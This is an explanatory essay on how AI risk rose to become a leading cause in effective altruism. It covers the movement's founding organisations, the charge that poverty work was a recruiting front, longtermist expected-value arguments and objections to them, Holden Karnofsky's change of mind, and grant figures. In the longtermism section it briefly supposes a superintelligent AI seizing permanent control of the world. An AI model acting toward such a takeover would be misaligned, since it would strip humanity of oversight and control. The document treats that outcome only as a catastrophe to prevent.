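# How AI risk became a leading cause in effective altruism

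## What effective altruism is and how it first met AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time, and the movement built around that idea. The movement took shape between 2007 and 2012, mainly in Oxford, New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. At first the public knew it, if at all, as a campaign to fund charities that save lives cheaply in poor countries, for instance by handing out bed nets to prevent malaria. AI risk has since become one of its leading causes. The term refers to the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

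In EA, a cause area is a broad problem that donors and workers can choose to address, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. Cause prioritisation means comparing cause areas to decide where extra resources would do the most good. Most comparisons weigh scale (how many lives a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and work already go to it) and tractability (how far extra effort would reduce it). For example, a donor might choose between fighting malaria and funding breast cancer research. Both diseases kill many people, but cancer research already has big budgets, so one more gift changes little there. Malaria attracts less money, and a cheap net measurably prevents deaths, so the donor buys nets.

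The movement's arguments about AI also often use the terms "existential risk" and "longtermism." An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that this future is the most important consideration.

### The founding organisations

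Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, belonged to an informal group of colleagues looking for good charities to support. The group often found no data on what charities achieved. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, an article on the movement's main discussion site, other members then paid the two to do the research full time, and in 2007 the pair set up GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few.

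Giving What We Can began with a calculation by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. He found that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a career. Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched the group in November 2009 for people willing to pledge part of their income. In its first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. The 2011 pledge committed members to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries (quoted in Gleiberman, 2023, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*).

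In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started a careers service, 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical working life. Its early advice included "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours then needed a shared legal body to hire staff, and 17 members voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA opened in 2012 and now supports the wider community and runs its conferences. Its founders did not intend it as a public presence, according to the EA Forum history, but the phrase "effective altruism" spread anyway.

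The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than all of these and had nothing to do with poverty. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute. *Timeline of AI safety* records that its stated mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It turned to reducing the danger from an unfriendly one only later, and took its present name in 2013.

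### Two groups in one house

The donors who gathered around GiveWell and Giving What We Can had usually started out feeling obliged to help the poor. Peter Singer, the philosopher most of them had read, argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save children dying far away. Economists tested aid programmes with randomised trials, which gave donors evidence about which gifts worked. In *My Effective Altruism Timeline* (2013), the donor Jeff Kaufman summed up his own path as "first altruism, then effectiveness".

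Readers of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to AI risk by a different route. Bostrom, a philosopher, led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, and wrote about threats to humanity's whole future. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and formed the basis of LessWrong, the main forum of what its members call the rationality community. Many of these readers made AI risk their top priority before anyone had coined the term "effective altruism". Their early funders included Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel at a 2009 conference on the future of AI, where both talked about saving the world, according to The New Atlantis.

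Tallinn's case for working on extinction risk rested on neglectedness, an argument that any GiveWell donor would have known from causes such as malaria. In *Existential Risk*, he grants that inequality and global warming are very important, but says that he could not make a significant difference to them and that people should look where their marginal impact is highest.

The groups overlapped from early on. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and both he and MacAskill posted on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians where existential risk was a regular subject. Members of both groups spent a week together in the Bay Area at the first EA Summit, which ran from 30 June to 6 July 2013, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. Leverage Research, a small research organisation, hosted the summit, and Singer, Thiel, Tallinn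 and Karnofsky were the keynote speakers.

Holly Morgan, who had helped start two of the poverty groups, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, kept a diary of the week. In *Effective Altruism Summit*, Morgan describes sharing a house with 75 other effective altruists and hearing eight organisations introduce themselves on the first day. MIRI was on the same programme as Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Singer spoke that evening over Skype. He said that his pond argument needed only one charity of proven effectiveness, and that GiveWell's work on the Against Malaria Foundation had supplied one. He also warned the audience against infighting.

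Thiel came in person the next evening and argued instead that the world needed new technology more than the spread of existing technology. Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, given its effects on animals in factory farms. He answered that moving resources towards technology would benefit everyone, including people in the developing world. On the Tuesday, Karnofsky talked about GiveWell, and Rob Wiblin of CEA led a session on choosing between causes. The event included three days of rationality training, and Morgan met many people who had come to EA through LessWrong.

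Money also connected the camps. In a reply to DPiepgrass's thread *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* (2022), Evan Gaensbauer identified Thiel as a repeat donor to both MIRI and Leverage. Six months after the Summit, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk came from that week. The remark appears in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), a transcript published by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Giles's undated notice for a local discussion evening, *Is existential risk reduction a good use of resources?*, described EA as a "friendly alliance" between people who put existential risk first and people who favoured poverty or animal causes.

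### The bait-and-switch charge

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses EA's founders of planning from the start to mislead donors and new members, using poverty to draw people in and then steering them towards AI. She relies heavily on the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp who spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums and analysed 4,836 documents. Gleiberman argues that EA operated on two levels, emphasising poverty to the public and new recruits, and existential risk to the committed core. She says vague phrases such as "doing good" let people move from one to the other without noticing a break. Her account is more careful than Weiss-Blatt's. She describes the AI agenda as "hidden in plain sight" and does not doubt that the people pursuing it sincerely believed they were doing good.

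The charge is that existential risk was present in EA from the start and that its leaders concealed it. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. MacAskill was listing existential risk as a cause in forum posts by 2010. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of CEA, was writing a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future while he ran the first American chapter of Giving What We Can. Journalists who in 2022 described longtermism as a recent addition to an anti-poverty movement were wrong about the Oxford founders.

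GiveWell, one of the two organisations from which the movement grew, fits badly with the account that poverty work served as cover for AI. Its grants and recommendations before 2014 concerned global health and development, and Karnofsky was then a public sceptic of MIRI.

Concealment is harder to establish. The most damaging evidence is a 2011 exchange on the forum Felicifia. A high-school student remarked that 80,000 Hours, then called High Impact Careers, only ever talked about lives saved. An anonymous user named Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right. Utilitymonster said the group's public face should be lives saved, but it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk) and direct resources there if a good opportunity arose. Gleiberman points out that Ord, MacAskill and others on the forum never disputed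 the user's claim to be a leader. Beckstead's conduct matches the advice, since he presented himself in press coverage from 2010 and 2011 as a campaigner against global poverty.

Other quotations in the case against EA are weaker evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered to him only for bringing people to "the actual plot", and in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. Scott Alexander, an influential blogger, agreed that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. These remarks show what prominent advocates of AI safety wanted, but neither man founded Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or CEA. Yudkowsky introduced his 2015 advice with "As I've said repeatedly", which suggests that people were not taking it. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications for MIRI, doubted the advice in 2016. In 2017 the EA blogger Ozy Brennan attacked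 people who gave only to MIRI but wrote introductions to EA full of poverty examples.

MacAskill wrote on LessWrong in 2012 that if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk dwarfs alleviating poverty. In the same message, he defended saving a life in the developing world as a good thing. Weiss-Blatt reports the whole remark early in her article, but in her conclusion she drops the "if" and presents the rest as his settled view.

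All this evidence comes from public sources. Gleiberman worked from pages that anyone could open, without interviewing anyone or creating forum accounts. By May 2012 the 80,000 Hours website had a page on Bostrom's institute under "Causes". The EA Forum lists an essay by Singer on preventing human extinction and another by Paul Christiano on the impacts of machine intelligence, dated four days apart in August 2013. GiveWell published notes of its discussion of existential risks with a specialist as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, an announcement of that year's gathering for LessWrong readers, described existential risk reduction as "more than ever" part of the movement. Singer's 2015 book for general readers ended with a chapter on Bostrom's argument and MIRI's case, although he introduced them as the further reaches of philosophers' conversations.

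A newspaper reader in 2013 would have missed nearly all of this. Publishing something on a forum for utilitarians does little to inform a person deciding whether to join a poverty campaign. Gleiberman is right that the movement's outreach was selective, and at least one leader recommended that it should be. It is a larger claim that the movement planned to deceive donors. Neither critic produces a case in which money given for malaria nets went to AI work, and Giving What We Can's 2011 pledge named poverty as its purpose. Members' own preferences also suggest that poverty was more than a front. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported global poverty as a cause, and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, the supposedly secret agenda.

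Some of the ambiguity comes from the definition of effective altruism. People who want to "do the most good" will favor malaria nets if they think nobody can predictably influence the distant future, and may favor AI safety, the research and policy work meant to reduce AI risk, if they think somebody can. A person may start with the first belief and reason their way to the second. MacAskill observed in 2012 that new members often did so. To an outsider, honest persuasion of this kind looks much like a recruiting funnel.

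Recruits disagreed about which they had been through. One forum member whom Gleiberman quotes took several years to accept longtermism and never felt duped. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was content to find the core of the movement focused on the far future, but uneasy that its public materials gave such a different impression. With some exaggeration, he compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, a community organiser, suspected his 80,000 Hours adviser of a hidden agenda to push him into AI work. By 2019 a guide was telling local organisers to mention a wide range of causes early, so that newcomers would not feel misled.

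The complaints are easier to understand if leaders changed their priorities before ordinary members did. One person who followed the movement from a distance remembered it that way. They recalled that a minority of ordinary members, who came from LessWrong, had always put AI risk first, but that this view was disproportionately common at CEA. Around 2014, people on Facebook occasionally said that some people at CEA saw poverty as a way to funnel newcomers towards AI. Gleiberman likewise finds that leaders endorsed the AI agenda more openly from about 2016, despite objections that CEA and its sister organisations were dictating priorities to everyone else. The same observer, whose memory of the dates is hazy, also recalled advocates of AI risk winning over other leading figures one at a time from about 2015, including Karnofsky in 2016, which is evidence against a plan from the start.

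## The reasoning that moved AI risk up the list

The argument that persuaded many of EA's leaders starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later life. If those later lives matter as much as present ones, even a slight reduction in the risk is worth a great deal.

### The longtermist argument

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He counted about ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that making sure settlement eventually happens matters far more than developing technology faster to bring it forward, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could change the date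 by decades at most. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

That comparison uses expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom's advice to utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being was, in short, "Minimize existential risk!" He did not say which risk was greatest.

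Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do now would shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and people can shift its course, then doing what is best for its long-run course matters most.

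Few people dispute the first step. The second depends on values as well as facts, because it assumes that extra happy lives make the world better, that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and that the billionth good century adds as much as the first. The third is about what people can achieve, and most of the later argument over AI concerns this step.

Beckstead also acknowledged a paradox he could not solve. The simplest assumptions that support his conclusion imply what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, beats any chance of a finite one. He argued that denying this means giving up other principles that seem obvious. He advised continuing to use the inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

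The movement's leaders were interested in Beckstead's thesis. MacAskill read every chapter. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, interviewed Beckstead about it in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), soon after Beckstead became a research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, later put numbers on the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Their benchmark for helping people now was malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. They asked whether $100 could do more for the far future. Their main estimate was that at least 10^24 people, possibly including digital minds, will live in the future. They repeated the calculation with 10^18 and 10^14. For the lowest figure, they assumed that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical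 mammal species.

Greaves and MacAskill argued that a gift can still have effects that far ahead if it changes the odds of the world entering a state that tends to persist. Extinction is one such state. Another is a world under the permanent control of a superintelligent AI, whether the AI seized power itself or a dictator used it to lock in his rule.

These are their estimates of the lives that $100 would save in expectation, against 0.025 for nets:

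| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI beats bed nets in every column, so the argument depends heavily on it, but AI also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids they have yet to find and what the search would cost. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for AI safety work. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying those guesses gives a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of catastrophe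 for $1 billion.

### What the comparison depends on

If malaria nets save a life for every $5,000 spent, a $1 million donation saves 200 people. For a donor who counts only the 8 billion people now alive, giving the same amount to reduce AI risk would match that if it cut the chance of extinction by 200 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40 million.

Suppose the donor also counts future people. If Earth held a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, 10^16 people would live in total. The break-even cut is then 200 divided by 10^16, or 1 in 50 trillion.

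Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but there is only one humanity, so no trial could distinguish a cut in risk of 1 in 40 million from a cut of 1 in 50 trillion or from none at all. Donors have to estimate the cut by judgment, and the result depends on that estimate. If benefits scale with spending, Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound implies that $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million. That saves an expected 80 of the people now alive, fewer than the nets would, but 100 million lives if the calculation covers 10^16 future lives.

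Other assumptions reverse even the longtermist result. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that spending to reduce AI risk does less good than spending on bed nets if the future holds only 10^14 people, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. They called this combination unreasonable, but conceded that the point was contentious. Any positive discount on future well-being would also defeat their argument.

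The size of the future multiplies harm as well as benefit. If a grant accidentally helped a careless AI developer and raised the risk by 1 in 100 million, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. A donor therefore needs to be confident that a grant would lower the risk, as well as believe that it could have an effect. Greaves and MacAskill thought it too pessimistic to suppose that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view seems reasonable for the field as a whole, but it is less obviously right for any particular grant.

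Greaves and MacAskill also addressed Beckstead's problem of long shots, known as fanaticism. They imagined a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Expected value favours the gamble, even though it would almost certainly save no one. They argued that society's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is far higher than one in a trillion. People wear seat belts against a risk of about one in a million over 500 miles of driving, and spending $1 billion on AI safety would be more likely than that to prevent a catastrophe. An individual gift of $10,000 is harder to defend this way, and they listed fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

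### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants longtermists that choices should be judged by their expected value and that future people matter as much as people alive today. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that if extinction risk is high, as many people who work on it believe, the future is worth much less than it seems.

He starts from a model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

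v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of this century, compared with almost a thousand times if the risk stays at 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which adds up to v/r. The gain is fr × v/r, and r cancels out:

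gain = fv

Removing this century's risk gains one century of human life, because the same danger returns in the next century. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

More generous assumptions add little to the value of safety work when the risk is high. If the value of each century grows by a fixed amount, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20% and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%. If people could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, the gain at r = 20% would be only five-ninths of a century. Under both assumptions, greater danger makes safety work less valuable.

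In the donor's case, suppose that ten billion people live in each century and that the risk is 20% per century. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives instead of 10^16, and the break-even cut in risk rises from 1 in 50 trillion to 1 in 250 million. That is only about six times smaller than the cut needed when counting only people now alive. The risk would have to be about one in a million per century for survival to be worth 10^16 lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 1 in 100 million, the gift still saves 500 expected lives against the nets' 200, so Thorstad's objection does not show that nets are the better buy, but the gift's advantage is no longer overwhelming.

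The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technologies but has not yet learned to manage them. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall sharply, in which case getting through this century would secure a very long future.

Thorstad agrees that this could restore the argument if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He assumes a 20% risk per century during the period and considers the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century at any of the later risks he considers, because humanity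 would probably not survive the period anyway. He doubts that growing wisdom, international unity or rising wealth would bring the risk down far enough.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside the route to safety that matters most to people worried about AI, which is that a superintelligent AI might end the danger by protecting humanity from everything else. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) relies on this possibility in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers. The blogger argues that one need not be confident of a safe future. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance of surviving long enough to reach it, the expected value of the future falls only a hundredfold.

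This is right as a point about expected value. In the donor's case, a 1% chance that risk soon falls to one in a million brings the expected future back to about 10^14 lives. But a commenter on the essay pointed out how much the argument now assumes. It began as a claim that a technology is dangerous and the future is large, but now also requires that the same technology, in good hands, remove nearly all other dangers for an extremely long time. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to accept this assumption, and nobody can measure the 1% chance.

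### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented. He initially had little patience with arguments of this kind, and in 2016 he traced how his view changed in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He found the subject fascinating and saw no reason to assume that a powerful AI would share human values. But MIRI put him off. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it, and its staff thought they might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, well ahead of everyone else. Most of the supporters he met told him the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made MIRI the best charity.

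He considered this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so vast that paying has the higher expected value, however unlikely the story. In a comment on a blog post by GiveWell (2010), a writer who appears to be Karnofsky agreed that future generations matter, but said he knew of no direct work on existential risk that he expected to do more for human survival than "everyday good works". Karnofsky later acknowledged that MIRI itself rejected Pascal-style arguments.

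In 2012 Karnofsky published his full critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His main technical objection, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that MIRI had neglected the possibility of building very powerful AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would act on its own plan in pursuit of a goal. Karnofsky thought that developers might be able to avoid much of the danger by building tools. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear written answer.

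Karnofsky's critique rested on the assumptions that any subject so important must have experts and that MIRI's staff were not those experts. He reasoned that if the real experts did not endorse MIRI's arguments, they probably had strong objections that they had not bothered to state. His best guess was that these objections had to do with tools and agents.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, without definite reasons for dismissing them. A conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also helped persuade him that MIRI's staff did not rely on infinitesimal chances. They argued that the key scenarios were at least 1% or 10% likely.

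Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought its message was very close to MIRI's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no researcher make the argument about tools that he had made. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that researchers had no unstated objections.

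Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error with rewards, made Holden Karnofsky think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also came to expect transformative AI sooner. He worried for a time that new attention, including a large gift from Elon Musk, meant the field was no longer neglected, but further investigation reassured him. In 2016 he called AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority for grants.

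Karnofsky had good reason to give up his old explanation of the experts' silence. If researchers had held strong objections, a widely read book would probably have drawn them out, as he had predicted, but it did not. Greaves and MacAskill cite a later survey that also supports his change of mind, in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the existential risk from human-level AI.

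But this only removed a reason for disbelief. Karnofsky concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that successful AI researchers often hadn't had time to think about long-term risks. If so, their failure to refute Bostrom is weak evidence that he was right. The people at a conference on AI risk were also probably not typical of the profession, and Karnofsky conceded that the open letter that followed was too broad to be a clear endorsement of the book.

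His trust in the EA community also made his reasoning partly circular. He thought better of the community partly because it had spotted AI risk early, and then gave more credence to the arguments about AI risk partly because he thought better of the community. He had some independent evidence for that trust, since his staff's research had also led them to farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, causes that effective altruists already favoured. He also disclosed that he shared a house with Beckstead, though he considered his social circle a minor influence.

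### The case from people alive today

If advanced AI may arrive within a few decades, most of its possible victims have already been born. Some effective altruists therefore argue that AI risk should be a priority even to someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist. Philosophers call such views "person-affecting" because they hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The readings Pablo (2023) lists on the EA Forum include Gregory Lewis's 2018 post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*.

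The donor's break-even figure is then 1 in 40 million, and the result depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill guess. If the risk is 0.1%, $1 million spent on AI safety saves 80 people, fewer than the 200 it would save if spent on nets. If the risk is 5%, as the surveyed researchers estimated, it saves 4,000. The two options save the same number of people at a risk of 0.25%. A person who puts the risk near the survey figure can therefore favour AI safety without counting 10^16 future lives.

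This margin is much thinner than the longtermist's, however, so the comparison depends on details that a longtermist can ignore. Some of the catastrophes in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate would leave people alive under an AI's rule. Their guess about what spending would achieve also dates from a time when Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on the problem, was spending under $30 million a year on it. As spending grows, each extra dollar probably achieves less. If $1 billion prevented only 0.05% of catastrophes, the two options would be equal again even at a 5% risk.

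In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only existing people matter. If extinction took an average of 40 years of life from each of them, he wrote, it would be roughly as bad as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He also saw that existing people might benefit from haste, because if advanced technology could greatly extend their lives, delaying it for safety would mean that some of them died of old age first. He concluded that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should always choose safety over speed, but one who cares only about existing people has to weigh the two.

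## How grants, career advice and conferences spread the priority

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, and 80,000 Hours has ranked it first among the world's problems since 2016. EA members as a group did not rate it as highly as global health until 2024. In the years between, the two organisations supported the cause with growing amounts of money and advice, and CEA introduced it to newcomers through conferences and a handbook.

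### From one grant to a standing programme

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the conference in January 2015 that helped change Karnofsky's mind. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. It invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of that, and nearly 300 applied. Open Philanthropy judged that Musk's money would not cover all the strong proposals and added $1,186,000 so the institute could support 37 projects.

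Open Philanthropy made this grant partly because it feared that talented applicants would lose interest in AI safety if the institute turned them down. The competition was the first formal one for academic work on the subject. The winners included Stuart Russell and a researcher at MIRI. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew after the institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the winning projects concerned deep learning, the technique later AI systems rely on.

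Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that the cause would get more senior staff time than any other, though not necessarily more money. He had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it so early. He now saw at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some technical problems were ready to work on.

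Another of Karnofsky's reasons for the programme was that a patient funder could increase the number of technically trained people thinking about AI risk. He expected this to be useful even if the early research turned out to be irrelevant, so recruitment was part of the programme's purpose from the beginning.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field). Coefficient does not specify whether the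 totals include grants for AI policy.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Kairos, which develops programmes for people entering AI safety, received $50 million for two years. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A grant now usually needs approval from only one person besides the one who investigates it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first discussing the idea with Jacob Tsimerman, the institute's founder.

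Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations. Both reasons are sensible if the forecasts are right. But Greaves and MacAskill estimated what $1 billion of careful AI safety spending could achieve, and one grantmaker now expects to commit that much in a year. Deciding quickly leaves less time to notice that a grant might backfire, though Coefficient says it has moved decisions to the staff who know each grant best.

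### Where the money goes

Global health still received the most money in 2025. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated for Giving What We Can that about $2 billion passed through more than 70 organisations that year, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half went to global health, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The share for reducing global catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to roughly 30%.

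Nearly all of that rise came from one organisation. Coefficient Giving put about half of its money into catastrophic risks in 2025, while GiveWell put all of its money into global health. Moore's estimates look quite different without them:

| Money counted | Global health, 2025 | Catastrophic risks, 2025 | Catastrophic risks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Without Coefficient Giving | 70% | 10% | 20% |
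| Without Coefficient Giving or GiveWell | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Excluding Coefficient, the share of giving that went to catastrophic risks fell. The rounded figures imply that the amount was about $100 million in both years, while giving to other causes grew. The shift towards catastrophic risks in 2025 therefore did not come from ordinary donors and smaller funds.

These estimates are rough, and Moore used an AI model to help sort the money by cause. "Catastrophic risks" also includes pandemics and nuclear war, so the share for AI alone is smaller. But several funders did not supply figures, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both support AI safety. Moore counts only money that went to charities that impact-focused evaluators recommended or funded.

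The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, is far more concentrated. About 86% of the $34 million it allocated in 2025 went to AI, and less than 8% to biosecurity. These figures come from a review of the websites of all 89 recipients. Some recipients work in two areas, so AI's share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%. The fund exists mainly to reduce existential risk, so its allocations are weak evidence of how the rest of the movement gives.

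AI safety funding depends heavily on Coefficient. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's 2025 giving to the field at about $400 million, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders listed. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some grants appear twice because they pass through two funders. The count also includes funders outside EA, such as the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research. Estimates can differ widely even for a single funder. Moore estimates that Longview moved about $30 million to all causes in 2025, half the bulletin's figure for AI safety alone.

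Small donors' options have also shifted toward AI. In 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations and is now part of CEA, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. For now, the new fund will support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved, because its staff see fewer opportunities in the rest of those fields and have little expertise in them.

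In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's charities from $175 million to $1 billion, so AI is not simply taking money from the poor. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge, made mainly because Coefficient expects other donors to have much more to give later. Coefficient's views on AI also played a part. If advanced AI arrives safely and makes the world much richer, poor countries may need less aid in future, so money for global health does more good if donors spend it soon.

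It is too early to tell from these announcements how Coefficient will divide its 2026 giving. Its commitments to AI and GiveWell alone total about $2 billion, as much as Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expected it to give to all causes that year. Some of Coefficient's commitments cover two or three years, which may explain part of the mismatch.

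### Career advice

80,000 Hours reached people before they had chosen a cause, and often before they had heard of EA. Many university groups used its articles to introduce people to the movement. The organization also covered factory farming, nuclear weapons and pandemics, though it ranked AI first.

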